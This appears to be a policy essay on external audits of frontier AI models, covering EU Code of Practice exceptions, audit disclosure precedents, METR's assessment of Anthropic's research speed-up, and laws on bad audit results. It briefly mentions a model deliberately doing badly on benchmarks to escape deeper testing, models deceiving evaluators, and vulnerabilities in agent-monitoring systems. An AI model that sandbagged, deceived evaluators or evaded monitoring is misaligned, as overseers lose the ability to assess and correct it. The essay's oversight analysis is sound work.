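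Longer testing has drawbacks too. It takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that evaluators test something different from what the public gets. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 only about four months apart. To give outsiders six months with Sonnet 4.5 without delaying it, the company would have had to let them start before Sonnet 4 was released.

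Six months for every release therefore seems impractical. Following the ASPIRE principle of proportionality, auditors could spend months on a model with new abilities, starting with early versions during training and ending with a shorter check of the finished model. They could spend much less time on a minor variant, if someone other than the developer decides which variants are minor.

### When the EU Code calls for outsiders

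The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign up agree to do a full risk assessment at least before putting such a model on the EU market. As part of that assessment, qualified independent outsiders must evaluate the model, in addition to the company's own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

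The chapter mostly sets aims and leaves the methods open, much as Anderljung and colleagues advised. For example, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must reduce the risk that the model deceives them. Companies need evaluators' permission to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs. This rule makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

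The European Commission text of the chapter requires enough time to do the work competently. It gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though *Expanding External Access* treats that figure as a requirement. Four weeks is still much longer than the evaluators of the two Claude models had.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The company judges each type of risk separately, and three conditions must hold:

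- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A talk called *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it doesn't need to start again with Sonnet. This is sensible because it saves evaluators' time.

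But the exception has weak points. The company itself decides whether the conditions hold, though it must leave a margin for uncertainty. The comparison also relies partly on simple benchmarks, so a model that deliberately does badly on them could escape the deeper testing meant to catch that behaviour. And the reference model may already have been on the market when the Commission published the chapter, in which case outsiders may never have evaluated it properly. If the company later finds that the reference model wasn't safe, it has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full process.

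The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint any. It can then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a company could plausibly use this exception for one of the dangers where outside testing matters most.

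## What should follow from an auditor's findings

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot will help people grow a dangerous pathogen, although its developer said it wouldn't. The auditor tells the developer, which releases its next model on schedule without fixing the fault. The developer may not have broken any rule, because its contract with the auditor kept the finding confidential and no law specified how it had to respond.

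Raji and colleagues report that auditors who work with a company's cooperation often sign contracts limiting what they may share, as the academics who audited Pymetrics did. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the auditor's work. The analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory audits found that confidentiality kept other researchers and campaign groups from verifying the reports and made the audits less effective at improving factory conditions.

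Companies may also insist on reading a report before the auditor publishes it. There is good reason to let them, since they can correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues want. But they can also argue about wording or delay an awkward report until after a launch. An auditor who expects an argument may write a milder first draft.

Publishing an audit report isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR could publish these findings but could not require Anthropic to redo the work.

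### A registry of audit reports

The registry of audit reports that Raji and colleagues propose would give regulators the results directly, along with leads for enforcement. Customers could use the summaries to compare products.

The reports would also help people write standards. IEEE P7013, an engineering standard on automated facial analysis, drew directly on the Gender Shades audit of face-recognition software. In New York, which has no registry for audits of hiring tools, researchers spent hundreds of hours just collecting the published ones.

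The proposal leaves open who would file the report. The auditor is the safer choice, because a company could still withhold an unfavorable report. It would also help if auditors registered each audit when it began, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Otherwise, if an audit was going badly, the company could end it before there was a report to file.

Brundage and colleagues also propose two versions of each report, a redacted or summarised one for outsiders and a full one for the company's executives and board. Regulators would receive the full version only "in some cases". This differs from the registry, because the details of a serious fault could then go no further than a complacent board.

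Disclosure costs money. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's financial reporting rules, and they warn that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups. But a company that spends billions on AI can easily afford a cost of that size.

### Publishing only part of a report

When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects an accounting firm, it publishes the faults it found in particular audits but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes those problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the criticisms stay private. Otherwise, the board publishes them. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems quickly, and the board doesn't have to win a lawsuit first.

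An AI auditor could use this method for weaknesses in a developer's procedures. METR says its staff found new vulnerabilities in March and October 2026 in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Publishing the full details of such a vulnerability before the company has fixed it would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring.

Twelve months is too long for AI, though, because a developer may replace the model before the year is over. The method also works better for weak procedures than for faults that are already hurting people, who need to know about them now. Someone other than the developer also has to decide whether the fix worked.

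The FDA relies less on threats in its practice with medical devices. For devices that need its approval before sale, the agency releases nothing about an application until it has made a decision. It then removes confidential information and publishes a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, with limited data. When a developer releases a new model, a regulator could similarly publish a summary of the tests, the results and the auditor's reasoning that doesn't reveal how to build or misuse the model.

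Doctors can rely on a medical device summary partly because FDA staff have read the whole file and could have refused approval. A summary of an AI audit deserves less trust if only the developer and an auditor it chose have seen the full version.

### What publicity has changed

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) named three companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered.

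| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, follow-up | Error rate for everyone, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released better software by the time of the follow-up. The two companies that the first audit had not named did worse than any of them. One of those two, Amazon, had an error rate for darker-skinned women close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before the first audit was publicized.

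This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test outsiders were likely to repeat, and may have worked hardest on that. Still, bad publicity for one company does not seem to have prompted its competitors to fix the same fault. An auditor who tests only one frontier developer probably shouldn't expect the others to fix their own models in response.

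Facebook's advertising shows why auditors need to check again after a company promises to fix a problem. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers use race to exclude people from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook said it would stop this. A year later, ProPublica bought more housing advertisements that excluded Black users, among other groups, and Facebook approved them. Civil-rights groups sued, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode.

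By then researchers had found a different problem. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job ads aimed at identical audiences and recorded whom Facebook showed them to. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. The differences came from Facebook's software, which predicted who was likely to be interested. An auditor who only repeated ProPublica's test would have missed this, so a follow-up audit has to look for new problems as well as check the old one. The case also suggests that publicity works better when backed by a lawsuit, since Facebook's voluntary promise had failed.

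Restaurant hygiene grades have a much more mixed record. Raji and colleagues cite a Berlin study in which mandatory publication of inspection results improved food businesses' compliance with safety rules, but other studies found similar schemes ineffective. Diners learn almost nothing from a grade if nearly every restaurant gets an A, and an analysis of grading in ten places found both grade inflation and inconsistent grades.

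If auditors gave a frontier model a single grade for safety, developers would press hard for the top grade, and auditors who wanted repeat business would be tempted to give it. The Gender Shades figures were harder to inflate because the auditors had no client to please and reported an error rate for each group of people.

Publicity can also put pressure on companies through their investors. Shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was. Publicity can also improve auditors' conduct. Some American states require certain financial auditors to let shareholders see their communications and records. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that this access makes the auditors behave better and communicate more clearly.

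### What METR found at Anthropic, and what readers can check

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

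METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

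Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4.

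The contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR reported that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

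That is a serious reason, since METR was worried partly about faster progress everywhere. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, so a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered.

A reader can still check some of the work. The published analysis shows how the estimate changes with different assumptions, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anyone can also compare the index with other tests of Anthropic's released models.

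But the released models' scores could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders can't test those models, and METR relied on Anthropic's records rather than testing them itself. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep research from speeding up further, so readers have to take METR's word on them. These bottlenecks may matter more for next year's risk than the exact size of this year's speed-up.

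Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Her point is strongest when, as here, there is no settled method and other experts might read the same evidence differently.

Even so, the assessment gave the public important information it wouldn't otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The company's unpublished version was less certain. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2 and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An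 evaluator with no right to publish could have pointed this out only to Anthropic.

The missing evidence has since led to a dispute with the British parliament. On 27 November, Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

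Byrne's request resembles the FDA's approach, in which the public gets a summary and an authority reads the rest. It addresses Anthropic's stated concern about rivals, provided that the committee can keep the evidence confidential. The committee would also need expert help to interpret that evidence. Relying on a company to cooperate voluntarily after the event is a poor way to arrange this. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A law that specified in advance who receives the full report would avoid the dispute.

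### What the law requires after a bad audit

Existing rules differ most in what happens when the result is unfavourable. The table covers two laws, a voluntary code and a bill.

| Rules | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The public, in a summary the employer posts | The employer may keep using the tool |
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators in full, and the public with confidential parts removed | The company has a month to say how it will fix the problems, or why it won't |
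| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The company reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable, and restricts or withholds the model if it isn't |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | The government and the developer at the same time | The auditor can keep its licence if the developer ignored its recommended fix |

New York relies almost entirely on embarrassment, which gives an employer with a poor result a reason not to publish it.

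The Digital Services Act is the most complete of these schemes. A platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may cut confidential material from the public version, but it must send regulators the full version and explain the cuts. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative. A negative audit opinion doesn't prove that the platform broke the law, and the European Commission must still investigate before it can impose a fine.

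Under the Code of Practice, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can read the evaluators' reports and question that decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would have good reason to put its warnings in writing.

In Illinois, a bad audit result may point to a violation of the state's AI safety law, and the attorney general can sue over such violations. But a developer that carefully follows a weak safety plan may never get a bad result.

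In California, where an audit can be evidence in a lawsuit, a developer that knew about a fault and ignored it would presumably find it harder to defend itself. But audits there are mostly voluntary, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to commission one.

None of these arrangements suits the chatbot that helps people grow a pathogen well. A month is a reasonable time to plan better complaint handling, but a long time to leave such a chatbot online. European aviation has a stricter rule for urgent faults, which requires the regulator to validate the manufacturer's correction. A similar rule for AI would need a regulator with enough expertise to tell a real fix from one that only blocks the auditor's prompts.
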